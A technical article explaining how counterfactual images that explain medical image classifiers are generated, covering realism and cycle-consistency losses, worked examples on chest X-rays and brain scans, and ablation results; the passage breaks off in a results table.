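# Realism and Cycle-Consistency Constraints in Counterfactual Images that Explain Medical Image Classifiers

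## What a counterfactual image is and why an unconstrained search fails

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an input image that a classifier assigns to a different class. In medicine, the classifier is usually a neural network that takes in a scan and returns the probability of a disease. The counterfactual image shows how that scan would have to look for the network to classify it differently. The network's output comes without an explanation, so doctors and auditors can use such images to check whether a diagnosis rests on signs of the disease or on something else in the picture. Most methods train a second network to generate the altered scan, which must look like a real scan and allow the original to be recovered from it. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) is a recent example that applies such a method to tuberculosis and brain tumour images. Researchers still disagree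 about how much the changes in these images reflect the classifier as opposed to the network that generated them.

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, start from a chest X-ray that their classifier labels positive for pleural effusion, a collection of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The fluid settles low in the chest, where it blunts the sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs and forms a curved upper edge, the meniscus. In the counterfactual image the meniscus is gone, and the same classifier labels the image negative. Most of the altered pixels lie low in the lung, where a radiologist would look for an effusion.

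The more common kind of explanation is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the scan that marks the pixels with the most weight in the decision. It shows only location, and Singla and colleagues point out that several diseases can affect the same region, so the maps for different diagnoses may look nearly alike. Pneumonia is even harder to explain this way because it appears on an X-ray mainly as a cloudy texture. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue in *GANterfactual* that a highlighted patch of lung leaves the reader to work out why the patch mattered. Zhao (2020) notes in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* that a doctor would naturally ask why the diagnosis is A rather than B. A counterfactual image shows how the scan would have to look for the classifier to choose B.

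Counterfactual explanations came to machine learning from philosophy by way of law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan, but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of which input values led to a score and which other values would have led to a different score, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the two sets of values differ as little as possible.

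For an image the variables are the pixels. Write x for the original scan, f for the classifier under explanation (already trained, and fixed from here on), y′ for the class we want it to output, and d for some measure of distance between two images. The task is then to find the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

In practice, Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where the first term penalises outputs that differ from the target, and increase the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target.

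### Why the nearest image is usually an adversarial example

Nothing in this formula mentions anatomy, and for images that turns out to be fatal.

A neural network is differentiable, so the search can compute, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score of the target class. It changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, then recomputes and repeats. Each change can be far too small to see, but the effects on the score add up across the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 X-ray.

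The distance term then favours this kind of solution. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 1/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1. Removing an effusion might mean changing a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.3 each, a distance of 15. Summing the absolute differences instead gives 257 for the faint noise and 750 for the patch. If both changes flip the decision, the search returns the noise.

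The result is an adversarial example, an input very close to a real one but changed so that the classifier gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a more general reason to expect this. A classifier is reliable on images that resemble its training data, and those images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. It has to extrapolate everywhere else, because it must assign every point in that space to one of a few classes. Real images of different classes lie far apart, so a search for a point close to a given scan but in another class will most likely end outside the region the training data covers, where the classifier's label means little.

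Medical classifiers are, if anything, worse in this respect than others. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked three two-class networks with a gradient search that caps the change to each pixel. With only two classes, an image that leaves the correct class must enter the other, so this is the counterfactual search with a limit on the distance from the original image instead of a penalty. At a cap of 1/255, which is at most one grey level on an ordinary display, accuracy fell from 93.99% to 0% on chest X-rays, from 91.03% to 0% on retinal photographs, and from 87.62% to 0.43% on skin lesions. Attacks on everyday photographs usually need a cap above 8/255. The X-ray network was weak even before the attack. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separates the classes on which 50% is chance, was only 61.25%,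 so its high starting accuracy was probably due in large part to one class outnumbering the other. The retinal network had a higher AUC of 81.91%, but its accuracy also fell to 0%.

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) used DenseNet-121, the same architecture as Singla and colleagues' classifier. Changing each pixel by at most 2.1% in a single gradient step cut its accuracy on 150 chest X-rays from 89.3% to 62.0%. They had fine-tuned it on only 600 images, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much accuracy a hospital system would lose, but the result is consistent with small pixel changes being able to mislead a classifier.

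A radiologist would learn little from such an image, because nothing visible has changed. When the difference is amplified, it looks like fine-grained noise, which Ma and colleagues found spread widely outside the lesion. Yet the same computation produced the explanation in the loan example. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives formal conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples coincide.

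Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, attribute the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples to the variables being changed. An applicant understands a change in income, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a person, and what people would count as evidence is spread over thousands of pixels. Freiesleben objects that this cannot be the definition and proposes instead that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may or may not be. A classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but one could still ask for the nearest scan without an effusion, which would show a chest without fluid. Both accounts are probably partly right, because Freiesleben's criterion separates the two kinds of image and Browne and Swift's point explains why a reader learns nothing from the adversarial ones.

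The noise may still accurately show what the classifier responds to, even though people can't interpret it. Freiesleben reports several competing explanations for why adversarial examples exist. In one, from Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbations consist of patterns that do predict the class in the training data but that humans don't use. If this is correct, any method that replaces the noise with something people can interpret could misrepresent what the classifier responds to.

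### From pixel search to a trained generator

Wachter and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first is a distance that favours large changes to a few variables over tiny changes to all of them. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and such a sparse change is no more instructive. The second is to require that x′ come from a "possible world". This constraint is needed even for data other than images. When Wachter and colleagues ran the plain search on a model of law students' grades with just three input variables, it changed a student's race, coded 0 or 1, to 0.3. Once they had fixed that variable, the search gave a grade average of −1.6.

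A third option is to change the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) shows that direct search on an ordinary network produces very high confidence but only high-frequency noise, while networks made robust to this kind of adversarial attack can yield visible class features. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) likewise treats plain attacks as impractical on non-robust networks. But an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use cannot replace it with a more robust one.

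The remaining requirement is that the image show a possible world, and the usual way to enforce it is to train a network to draw the change instead of searching over pixels. This network, the generator, takes the original scan and produces the altered one. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated scans and learns to tell them apart. The two train against each other, so when the discriminator detects a difference that marks a scan as generated, the generator adjusts to remove it. This is also called adversarial training, and the pair is called a generative adversarial network (GAN), but "adversarial" here refers to the discriminator's role as opponent and is unrelated to adversarial examples. A realism constraint is any term that pushes generated images towards the distribution of real ones, and the most common kind uses a discriminator's output.

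The simplest way to teach a generator to remove an effusion would be to train it on pairs of images showing the same chest with and without fluid. Mertes and colleagues note that paired datasets are rare in image classification generally, and in medicine they are hard to obtain. A patient whose effusion has drained returns days or weeks later, breathes in to a different depth, stands at a slightly different angle and perhaps has a new tube in place, so the two films differ in more than the fluid. Many patients have no healthy film.

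So the training has to be unpaired. The generator gets scans with the disease and scans without it, from different people, and learns to turn the diseased scans into plausible healthy ones. But a discriminator that checks only for plausibility will accept any convincing healthy chest, including somebody else's. In the extreme case, Zhao writes, the generator erases the original and draws a new image of the other class, and the user might as well have received a random healthy scan.

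The cycle is meant to prevent this. In CycleGAN, the architecture that made unpaired translation popular, a second generator learns the reverse translation, from healthy to diseased. During training, each scan passes through both generators, and the cycle-consistency term penalises any difference between the original and the result. If the first generator had discarded the shape of the ribs or the position of a pacemaker, the second should be unable to restore it. Other designs use a single generator for both translations. A later section gives the formula for the cycle-consistency term and the rest of the training objective.

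### Realism, validity and faithfulness

Neither the discriminator nor the cycle-consistency constraint involves the classifier being explained. Mertes and colleagues point out that a plain CycleGAN therefore translates between the two classes of the dataset without explaining any particular classifier. Even a classifier that is always right might use only some of the features that separate the classes, since several may be redundant. Explanation methods therefore add a term that rewards the generator when the classifier gives the desired output on the altered image.

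A realistic image can fail to change the classifier's decision. Singla and colleagues compared their method with a plain CycleGAN on three findings. The CycleGAN images were more realistic in every comparison by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares feature statistics of real and generated image sets. The distances for their own method were 1.3 to 4.3 times as large. They used a strict criterion for a changed decision, requiring the classifier's output to move by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this criterion, the CycleGAN changed the decision in only about half of cases (43% for an enlarged heart, 49% for effusion and 57% for fluid in the lung tissue), while their method did so in 91%, 97% and 98%.

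A counterfactual image therefore needs three separate checks: whether it looks real (usually called realism), whether it changes the classifier's decision (validity), and whether the change it shows matches what the classifier uses (faithfulness).

An adversarial example looks real to the eye but leaves statistical traces in the classifier's internal features. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on these features, and the detectors separated attacked medical images from clean ones with an AUC above 98%. A discriminator might pick up the same traces, but it works from the image rather than from those features, so the detectors' success does not guarantee that it will. Zhao worried that a classifier term would drive the generator towards adversarial examples but reports that this did not happen, probably because the discriminator prevented it. Those experiments used handwritten digits,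 letters and Chinese characters, and Zhao gives no measurement to support the claim.

Anyone can check validity by running the classifier on the new image, but there is no such test for faithfulness. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, 2020), which works with faces, treats plausibility, success in changing the decision and size of the change as three competing goals, and searches for the best compromises among them. Freiesleben's loan example shows why size is a partial proxy for faithfulness. Suppose the applicant receives a counterfactual that raises the salary and also changes the gender from female to male, although gender has no effect on the model. The decision flips, but the applicant will wrongly conclude that gender was part of the cause. A generator that clears an effusion and also makes the heart slightly smaller can mislead in the same way, even when the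 image looks real and changes the decision.

### Explaining a classifier and depicting a disease

Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual explanation describes a model's behavior, which need not reflect reality. This is easy to forget in medical imaging, where it is natural to want an X-ray with the disease removed, but such an image is different from an explanation of the model. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) separate simulating a plausible pathology from auditing a model, and argue that an audit should reveal exactly those cases where a small, medically meaningless change flips the decision. They also question whether an audit needs realism at all, a view that belongs with the methods that use no generator.

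The aims of explaining the classifier and depicting a recovered patient conflict when the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Suppose most of the effusion films in a training set came from one portable machine that prints a small marker in the corner, and the classifier learned to detect effusion by the marker. A faithful counterfactual would delete the marker and leave the fluid. It would correctly explain the classifier's decision but would not be a believable picture of a recovered patient.

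A generator trained on the same two sets of films, which differ in both the marker and the fluid, may well remove both. The classifier's decision flips and the image looks real, but the reader mostly notices that the fluid is gone. The vanishing meniscus in Singla and colleagues' X-ray is open to the same doubt. The meniscus could vanish because the classifier relied on it, or because the generator had learned what a chest without an effusion looks like.

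## The training objective, term by term

A generator removes an effusion from an X-ray because doing so lowered its loss during training. That loss is a weighted sum of terms, only some of which involve the classifier being explained, so the formulas help show where a change in the image can come from. Two designs for chest X-rays contain most of the terms that later methods reuse. Mertes and colleagues added a classifier term to a CycleGAN and called the result GANterfactual. Singla and colleagues trained a single generator that takes the desired classifier score as an input.

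### A CycleGAN with a classifier term

GANterfactual explains a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into normal and pneumonia. The classifier is a modified version of AlexNet, an older architecture. Mertes and colleagues trained it on 10,403 X-rays from a Radiological Society of North America dataset, and it classified 91.7% of the test X-rays correctly. They did not try to improve it, because users also need explanations of a classifier's mistakes. They then trained the generators on the same training X-rays, separated by label.

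Let x be a film with pneumonia and y a normal film. The generator G turns x into a normal-looking film, and the generator F turns y into a film with pneumonia. Each generator has its own discriminator, which outputs the probability that a film is real. With D as the discriminator for normal films, the adversarial loss for G is

L_adv(G, D) = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

where E means the average over the training films. Training adjusts D to raise this value and G to lower it. If D gives real normal films a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the loss is −0.21. If G improves until D can do no better than 0.5 on both, it falls to −1.39. F trains in the same way against a discriminator D′ for films with pneumonia.

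This loss is the realism constraint. Real films contain neither the fine-grained noise of an adversarial example nor the blur a generator produces when it averages over several plausible lungs, so D can learn to reject images with either flaw. Mertes and colleagues used PatchGAN discriminators, which score each patch of the film separately instead of scoring the whole film at once. The term therefore probably penalizes unrealistic texture more than mismatches between distant parts of the chest, which suits a disease that shows up mainly as cloudiness.

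D never receives x and G(x) side by side, so preserving the patient's identity falls to the cycle-consistency term:

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel differences. The objective replaces Wachter and colleagues' distance d(x, x′) with the requirement that F recover x from G(x), so the formula doesn't compare x and G(x) directly. A generator that turned every film into its photographic negative would have a loss of zero under this term as long as F turned it back again, and only the discriminator would penalize it.

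The self-reconstruction term, which Mertes and colleagues call the identity loss, gives each generator a film that already belongs to its target class:

L_self = E[‖G(y) − y‖₁] + E[‖F(x) − x‖₁]

G should return a normal film unchanged. This requirement discourages changes unrelated to the disease, such as brightening every film.

The classifier term compares the classifier's two output probabilities, one per class, with a fully certain answer for the target class and takes the squared error. If f is the probability of pneumonia and 1 − f the probability of a normal film, this comes to

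L_cls = 2 E[f(G(x))²] + 2 E[(1 − f(F(y)))²]

The penalty is 1.62 for a supposedly healthy film that the classifier still scores at 0.9 for pneumonia, and 0.02 for one that it scores at 0.1. The term discourages convincing pictures of recovery that don't change the classifier's prediction. Mertes and colleagues chose a target of complete certainty so that lay readers would see a pronounced change, and GANterfactual's images are therefore exaggerated by design. They note that a target of 0.49 against 0.51 would keep the image nearer the decision boundary. That would also be closer to the smallest change that Wachter and colleagues had in mind.

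The full objective, with the published weights, is

L = L_adv(G, D) + L_adv(F, D′) + 10 L_cyc + L_self + L_cls

The terms are on different scales, so the cycle term's weight of 10 does not by itself show that it dominates. Suppose the reconstruction is off by 0.02 per pixel. If the software averages over pixels, as is common, the weighted cycle term is 0.2, a tenth of the classifier term's maximum for one film. If it sums over the 262,144 pixels of a 512 by 512 film, as the formula is written, the weighted term is over 52,000 and the rest of the objective would be negligible, so training presumably used the average.

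A less visible weakness is that the two sets of training films are sorted by label, not by the classifier's decision. Mertes and colleagues require G to alter any film the classifier classifies as pneumonia so that it is then classified as normal. But a film labeled pneumonia still trains G even if the classifier already classifies it as normal. Its classifier term is close to zero from the start, so the pressure to change it comes almost entirely from D, which learned from the labels.

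### A generator that takes the score as an input

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, wanted a series of images that shows the decision changing gradually. The user turns a knob and watches the scan move from a confident negative to a confident positive. In this first version the knob set a shift δ in the classifier's output. The chest X-ray version that followed uses the desired score c itself, and its explanation function is

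I(x, c) = G(E(x), c)

The encoder E compresses the film into a latent code, a compact numerical description, and the generator G produces a new film from that code and the requested score c. The same generator can add or remove an effusion, because the two tasks differ only in c.

A continuous c is awkward for this kind of network, so Singla and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. Each bin has its own settings in the generator's normalisation layers, which rescale the features the generator uses to build the image. More bins would give smoother transitions, but every training batch needs films from every bin. Ten was the largest number that fitted in memory and trained stably. They filled each bin with 2,500 to 3,000 films that the classifier had not trained on, and built separate explainers for an enlarged heart, effusion and fluid in the lung tissue.

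The bins sort films by the classifier's own score, where GANterfactual sorts them by label. This affects the realism constraint, because the discriminator receives each film together with a bin number n and judges whether the two belong together:

D(x, n) = r(x) + Σ vᵢ · φ(x), summed over all i below n

Here r(x) measures how real the film looks regardless of its bin, φ(x) is a list of features the discriminator extracts, and each vᵢ is a learned set of weights. In a standard projection discriminator, each bin has its own unrelated weights. Singla and colleagues instead add the weights up, because the bins are ordered and a film in bin 7 has passed the six thresholds below it. Neighbouring bins then share most of their weights, which should help the images change gradually.

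In the 2019 version the discriminator minimises a hinge loss,

L_D = E[max(0, 1 − D(x, n))] + E[max(0, 1 + D(I(x, c), m))]

where n is the bin of the real film's score and m the bin of the requested score c. The loss reaches zero once real films score above 1 and generated films below −1. The generator minimises −D(I(x, c), m).

This discriminator gives low scores to blurred films and to sharp films that do not resemble the real ones in the requested bin. But real films in a bin also share features that the classifier does not use. For example, the imagined classifier from the previous section detects effusion by a marker in the corner. Its top bin holds films with the marker, most of which also show fluid, so the discriminator can learn both features.

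In Zhao's design, an auxiliary classifier attached to the discriminator learns the classes from the data and pushes the image towards the target class, while a separate loss ties the result to the fixed classifier being explained. In Singla and colleagues' design, the realism constraint itself carries some information about the class.

The classifier term compares the requested score with the score of the generated film, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single finding, writing x_c for I(x, c), it is

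KL = c log(c / f(x_c)) + (1 − c) log((1 − c) / (1 − f(x_c)))

This term is zero when the classifier returns exactly the requested score. Unlike GANterfactual's term, it also penalises overshooting. If the requested score is 0.6 and the classifier returns 0.95, the loss is 0.56. The formula puts the two scores in the same order as the 2019 paper. The chest X-ray paper reverses them, but the 2019 order is probably the one to use, because the reversed order would make the loss infinite for a request of exactly 0 or 1 unless the classifier matched it perfectly.

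Training the generator on this term requires the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, so a classifier that returns only a score would not be enough. Singla and colleagues still call the classifier a black box because they never look at its internal layers.

Two reconstruction terms complete the objective. The self-reconstruction term requires the explainer to return the original film when asked for the score the film already has, I(x, f(x)) = x. The cycle-consistency term requires it to return the original film when asked for a different score and then for the original one, I(I(x, c), f(x)) = x. The 2019 version measures both with the plain L1 distance and weights them equally. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024), which used this explainer as a baseline, lists one more term, a classification loss on the reconstructed input. This loss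 penalizes a reconstruction that looks right but has lost whatever the classifier responds to.

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) keeps this objective and adds several knobs, each meant to change the image in a different way. In its example, a melanoma classifier relies on surgical markings as well as on the colour and size of the lesion. A single counterfactual might change only the lesion and so fail to reveal the reliance on markings. *DISSECT* therefore trains another network to predict, from an original and its altered version, which knob produced the change. The generator is penalised when the prediction is wrong, so each knob has to produce a recognisably different change. The discriminator, as written in the paper, does not take the bin as an input, which leaves the classifier term to steer the score.

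They also argue that a generator trained on the classifier's signal supports fidelity "by design". This is true of the classifier's score, but the term falls to zero once the score is right and then doesn't discourage additional changes that the classifier ignores.

### Weighting the reconstruction by anatomy

A plain L1 loss counts every pixel equally, so a small object contributes little to it. Networks that encode and redraw an image tend to drop small or uncommon details, such as pacemakers, screws and other hardware on a chest X-ray. Singla and colleagues worried that a reader who sees a pacemaker vanish from the counterfactual image may think the image shows another patient, or that removing the device changed the classifier's decision.

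Their context-aware reconstruction loss brings in two more pretrained networks, both of which stay fixed. A segmentation network S marks the lungs, the heart and the background, and an object detector O finds devices. With x̂ as the reconstructed film, the loss is

L_rec(x, x̂) = Σⱼ (mean of |x − x̂| inside region j) + KL(O(x) ‖ O(x̂))

Averaging within each region and then adding the averages gives small regions more influence than averaging over the whole film. Suppose the heart covers 6,000 of the film's 65,536 pixels and the reconstruction is off by 0.1 on 600 of the heart's pixels. The average error from those pixels is 0.0009 over the whole film and 0.01 over the heart, about eleven times as much.

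A pacemaker is not one of the regions, though, and the averaging helps it less when it lies over the lung or the chest wall. To make up for this, the detector draws boxes around the devices in the original film, estimates the probability that each box contains an object, and repeats the estimate for the same boxes in the reconstruction. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the penalty is 0.79.

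The supporting segmentation network was trained on only 385 films from two other collections. The detector was trained on only 300 hand-annotated films per type of object, and its accuracy was only 80%. Even so, the loss that uses these networks helped keep devices in the images. Among films with a pacemaker, the detector still found it in 52% of the counterfactual images, compared with 40% under the plain L1 loss. For other hardware, the figures were 63% and 32%. Some of the missing devices must be detector errors, but many evidently do still disappear.

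One possible reason is that Singla and colleagues' formula applies the loss only to the two reconstructions, not to the counterfactual image itself. A pacemaker must reappear when the original X-ray is reconstructed from the counterfactual, but the loss doesn't specify how the counterfactual should encode it. The obvious way is to draw the pacemaker there, but a later section describes others.

### One X-ray through a training step

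This example uses invented numbers but follows the steps of the chest X-ray explainer, with the hinge loss from 2019. The X-ray shows an effusion and a pacemaker. The classifier gives it a score of 0.93 for effusion, which falls in bin 10. The requested score for this step is 0.05, which falls in bin 1.

The encoder compresses the film and the generator draws a new one with the settings for bin 1. This early in training, the fluid has only faded and the pacemaker has become a grey smudge.

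The discriminator then scores the original film paired with bin 10 and the new film paired with bin 1. If the scores are 0.4 and −0.3, the discriminator's loss is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and training adjusts its weights to push the two scores further apart. Singla and colleagues update the discriminator five times for every update of the encoder and generator, so it has several chances to learn to detect the smudge before the generator changes. The new film's score of −0.3 gives the generator an adversarial loss of 0.3.

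Next, the classifier scores the new film at 0.70 instead of the requested 0.05, which makes the classifier term 0.96. The gradient of this term runs back through the fixed classifier to the pixels of the new film, as in the direct search that produces adversarial examples. But here it continues into the weights of the generator and encoder, which must also work for thousands of other films and produce images that pass the discriminator. This makes it harder to produce a noise pattern tailored to one film.

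The generator first reconstructs the original with the settings for bin 10. The errors in the three regions add up to 0.15, and the detector's confidence in the pacemaker falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which adds 0.23 and brings the loss to 0.38. The encoder then processes the new film with the faded fluid, and the generator tries to reconstruct the original from it with the same settings. The regional errors for this second reconstruction add up to 0.24, and the detector's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which adds 0.79 and brings the loss to 1.03.

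In their supplement, Singla and colleagues give the adversarial loss and the classifier term a weight of 1 each, and the reconstruction terms a weight of 0.5. The total is 0.3 + 0.96 + 0.5 × (0.38 + 1.03), or about 1.97. Training then adjusts the parameters of the encoder and generator slightly to lower this total. The classifier term contributes the most in this example, so the next version of the film will probably show less fluid, or less of whatever else raised the classifier's effusion score.

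### Moving the cycle into latent space

*LeapFactual* (2025) notes that methods of this kind must retrain the generative model for each new classifier, which is resource-intensive and complex. One way to avoid this is to train a good image generator once, freeze it, and learn only how to move through its latent space, the space of codes from which it generates images.

Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, do this with two small networks. An encoder finds the code z of the original image, the network g moves it to a new code, and the frozen generator G draws the counterfactual image x′ = G(g(z)). The network h learns the way back, so that h(g(z)) should equal z. (Both networks act several times in a row, in small steps.) Their cycle-consistency term adds three distances:

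L_cyc = ‖z − h(g(z))‖₁ + ‖x − G(h(g(z)))‖₁ + the difference in features

The last part compares a pretrained classifier's inner-layer representations of the original and restored images. The full objective also has an adversarial loss and a classifier term, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives the target class. Khorram and Li included the adversarial loss because drawing from a trained generator's latent space helps keep images realistic but does not guarantee it.

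They also add a direct penalty on the difference between x and x′, which GANterfactual and the progressive explainer leave out, together with terms that favour few and local changes. A large change is therefore penalised even if it is reversible. However, their method originally only switched the class and did not target a requested score. The GdVAE paper had to add a loss for that.

The frozen generator makes the method difficult to apply to medical images. If the generator cannot reproduce a particular patient's pacemaker, or the encoder leaves it out of the code, g and h cannot restore it. The distance between z and h(g(z)) can then be zero even though the pacemaker is missing from every generated image. Khorram and Li tested the method on handwritten digits, clothing and animals, but not on medical scans. For the high-resolution animal images they started from random codes, so the "originals"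 were themselves generated, whereas a hospital has to start from the patient's actual image.

Zia, Wahab and colleagues apply the idea to brain scans in *Visual Attribution using Adversarial Latent Transformations*. They train an autoencoder, which learns to encode a scan and reconstruct it from the code, on both normal and abnormal scans. A generator then computes a code for the change and adds it to the abnormal scan's code, and the decoder turns the result into an image of the normal counterpart. They edit codes because they suspect that a generator editing pixels directly could fool the discriminator with imperceptible noise. Their objective includes a "classification loss", but the network used to compute it is the discriminator for normal scans. They say they aim to map the disease, not to explain a classifier's decision.

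### Cycle-consistent attribution without a classifier

Leaving the classifier out can be a deliberate choice. Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, reason that a classifier needs only the most telling features to get the label right. An explanation of its decision might then mark one corner of a tumour, while a doctor wants to see all of it. Their method, CX-GAN, drops the classifier and learns a change map M, an image that turns the diseased scan into its healthy counterpart when added to it:

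healthy counterpart = x + M(x)

The adversarial loss requires x + M(x) to look like a real healthy scan. A second generator F adds disease, and the cycle-consistency term requires F(x + M(x)) to match x, with the corresponding condition for healthy scans. The objective has no other terms. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* uses the same components, but one generator produces the healthy scan directly and the other produces a map that restores the disease when added to that scan.

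That paper's stated main objective is to explain model decisions, but the classifier f appears nowhere in CX-GAN's loss. Suppose a hospital has two effusion classifiers, one that responds to the fluid and one that responds to the marker in the corner. CX-GAN would train identically for both and produce the same pictures. Those pictures can show how the diseased scans in a dataset differ from the healthy ones, but not which classifier relies on the marker.

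The evaluation suits the purpose of mapping disease. Zia and colleagues compared the change maps with experts' outlines of the lesions, scoring overlap as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. On tuberculosis X-rays, CX-GAN scored 74.7%, while Grad-CAM, a common saliency method that, unlike CX-GAN, depends on a classifier, scored 32.3%. On brain tumours, the scores were 91.4% and 54.7%. A faithful explanation of a classifier that looked only at a tumour's edge would score poorly on this measure, so Grad-CAM's lower scores do not show that it explains its classifier badly.

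The same experiment included an earlier method, VA-GAN, which also learns a map to add to the scan but has no cycle, so the result only has to look healthy. VA-GAN scored 29.2% on tuberculosis, far below CX-GAN, and Zia and colleagues attribute its false alarms to the missing constraint. On brain tumours, however, it scored 89.5%, almost level with CX-GAN and well above the 77.1% of a two-stage version of CX-GAN that also used a cycle. The cycle seems to have helped most where the signs of disease are faint and chests differ in many other ways, though it is not the only difference between the methods.

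## Ablation experiments: what is lost when one term is removed

In an ablation experiment, researchers retrain the same model without one term of its objective and check which measurements get worse. This gives a better indication of what the cycle alone contributes than comparing CX-GAN with VA-GAN, which can't isolate its effect.

Singla and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on their chest X-ray explainer, using MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 377,000 chest X-rays. They set the weight of the adversarial loss, the classifier term or the reconstruction terms to zero and left the other two weights unchanged. They repeated this for an enlarged heart, effusion and fluid in the lung tissue.

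The researchers used a separate measure for each term. They measured realism with FID, computed separately for films that the classifier scores below 0.2 (normal) and above 0.8 (abnormal). A counterfactual image again counts as valid only if the classifier's output moves by more than 0.8. To test identity preservation, they took films in which their object detector found a pacemaker and counted how often it still found one in the counterfactual image.

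| Measure | Finding | Full objective | No adversarial loss | No classifier term | No reconstruction terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, normal films (lower is better) | Enlarged heart | 166 | 200 | 174 | 160 |
| | Effusion | 146 | 210 | 150 | 149 |
| | Fluid in lung tissue | 149 | 169 | 153 | 155 |
| FID, abnormal films (lower is better) | Enlarged heart | 137 | 189 | 138 | 140 |
| | Effusion | 122 | 178 | 120 | 130 |
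| | Fluid in lung tissue | 102 | 170 | 109 | 120 |
| Validity | Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| | Effusion | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| | Fluid in lung tissue | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Pacemaker preserved | – | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Without the adversarial loss, FID rose in all six comparisons, by 13% to 67%, but validity fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The classifier term can evidently flip nearly every decision without the discriminator, though Singla and colleagues report that the resulting images look very different from real X-rays. They found a similar pattern with xGEM, an older method that searches the latent space of a generator trained without a discriminator. Its validity matched that of their own method for an enlarged heart and effusion but was only 0.66 for fluid in the lung tissue, and its FID was 3.5 to 12.5 times that of a plain CycleGAN. They had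 to adapt xGEM from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256, which may have made its images worse.

Pacemaker preservation also collapsed without the adversarial loss, even though the reconstruction terms remained. One likely reason is that the detector was trained on real films and can't detect a pacemaker in an image that no longer looks like those films. Another is that the reconstruction terms don't apply to the counterfactual image itself, so without a discriminator, training does less to make the generator draw the pacemaker there.

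Removing the classifier term more than halved validity and barely affected FID, but validity stayed above 0.4. The supplement describes the missing part as the KL divergence alone, which would mean the discriminator still scored whether each film matched its bin. This reading isn't certain, because the formula puts the KL divergence and the discriminator's bin matching under one weight. If it is right, what the discriminator had learned about the features shared by films in a bin was enough to flip more than two-fifths of the decisions. The classifier may not use some of those features, and the generator would have learned to change them as well.

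Removing the reconstruction terms left FID and validity about the same for an enlarged heart and effusion and made them somewhat worse for fluid in the lung tissue. Pacemaker preservation fell from 0.52 to 0.19. A generator can therefore score almost as well as the full model on two of the three measures even if it often fails to preserve patient-specific details. With a plain L1 loss, pacemaker preservation was 0.40, so most of the benefit comes from having any reconstruction loss, and weighting by anatomy and devices adds the last 0.12. The weighting matters more for other hardware, where it nearly doubled preservation.

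The table gives one number per version and doesn't report the spread between training runs, so small differences such as 166 against 160 mean little. The large differences are consistent with each term's purpose. But setting the reconstruction weight to zero removes both self-reconstruction and the cycle, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss in pacemakers is due to the cycle. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also gave the two terms a single weight, and their ablation varied only the part that keeps the concepts distinct.

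### Removing the cycle term alone

*Born Identity Network* (Oh, Yoon and Suk, 2020) reports an ablation on brain MRI that removes the cycle term alone. The classifier sorts scans into normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease with 73.8% accuracy. The generator takes a scan and any of the three classes as a target and produces a change map to add to the scan. The objective has an adversarial loss, a classifier term, a cycle-consistency term and a penalty on the size of the map, but no self-reconstruction term.

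To make a reference for the maps, they took 12 people whose scans covered the whole course from normal cognition to Alzheimer's disease and subtracted each person's earlier scan from the later one. They then computed the normalised cross-correlation between this difference and the generated map. A value of 1 means the two patterns match, even if one is stronger, and 0 means they are unrelated. There are two scores, apparently one for each direction of change.

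| Version | Brain MRI, + | Brain MRI, − | Synthetic shapes, + | Synthetic shapes, − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 0.364 | 0.201 | 0.537 | 0.452 |
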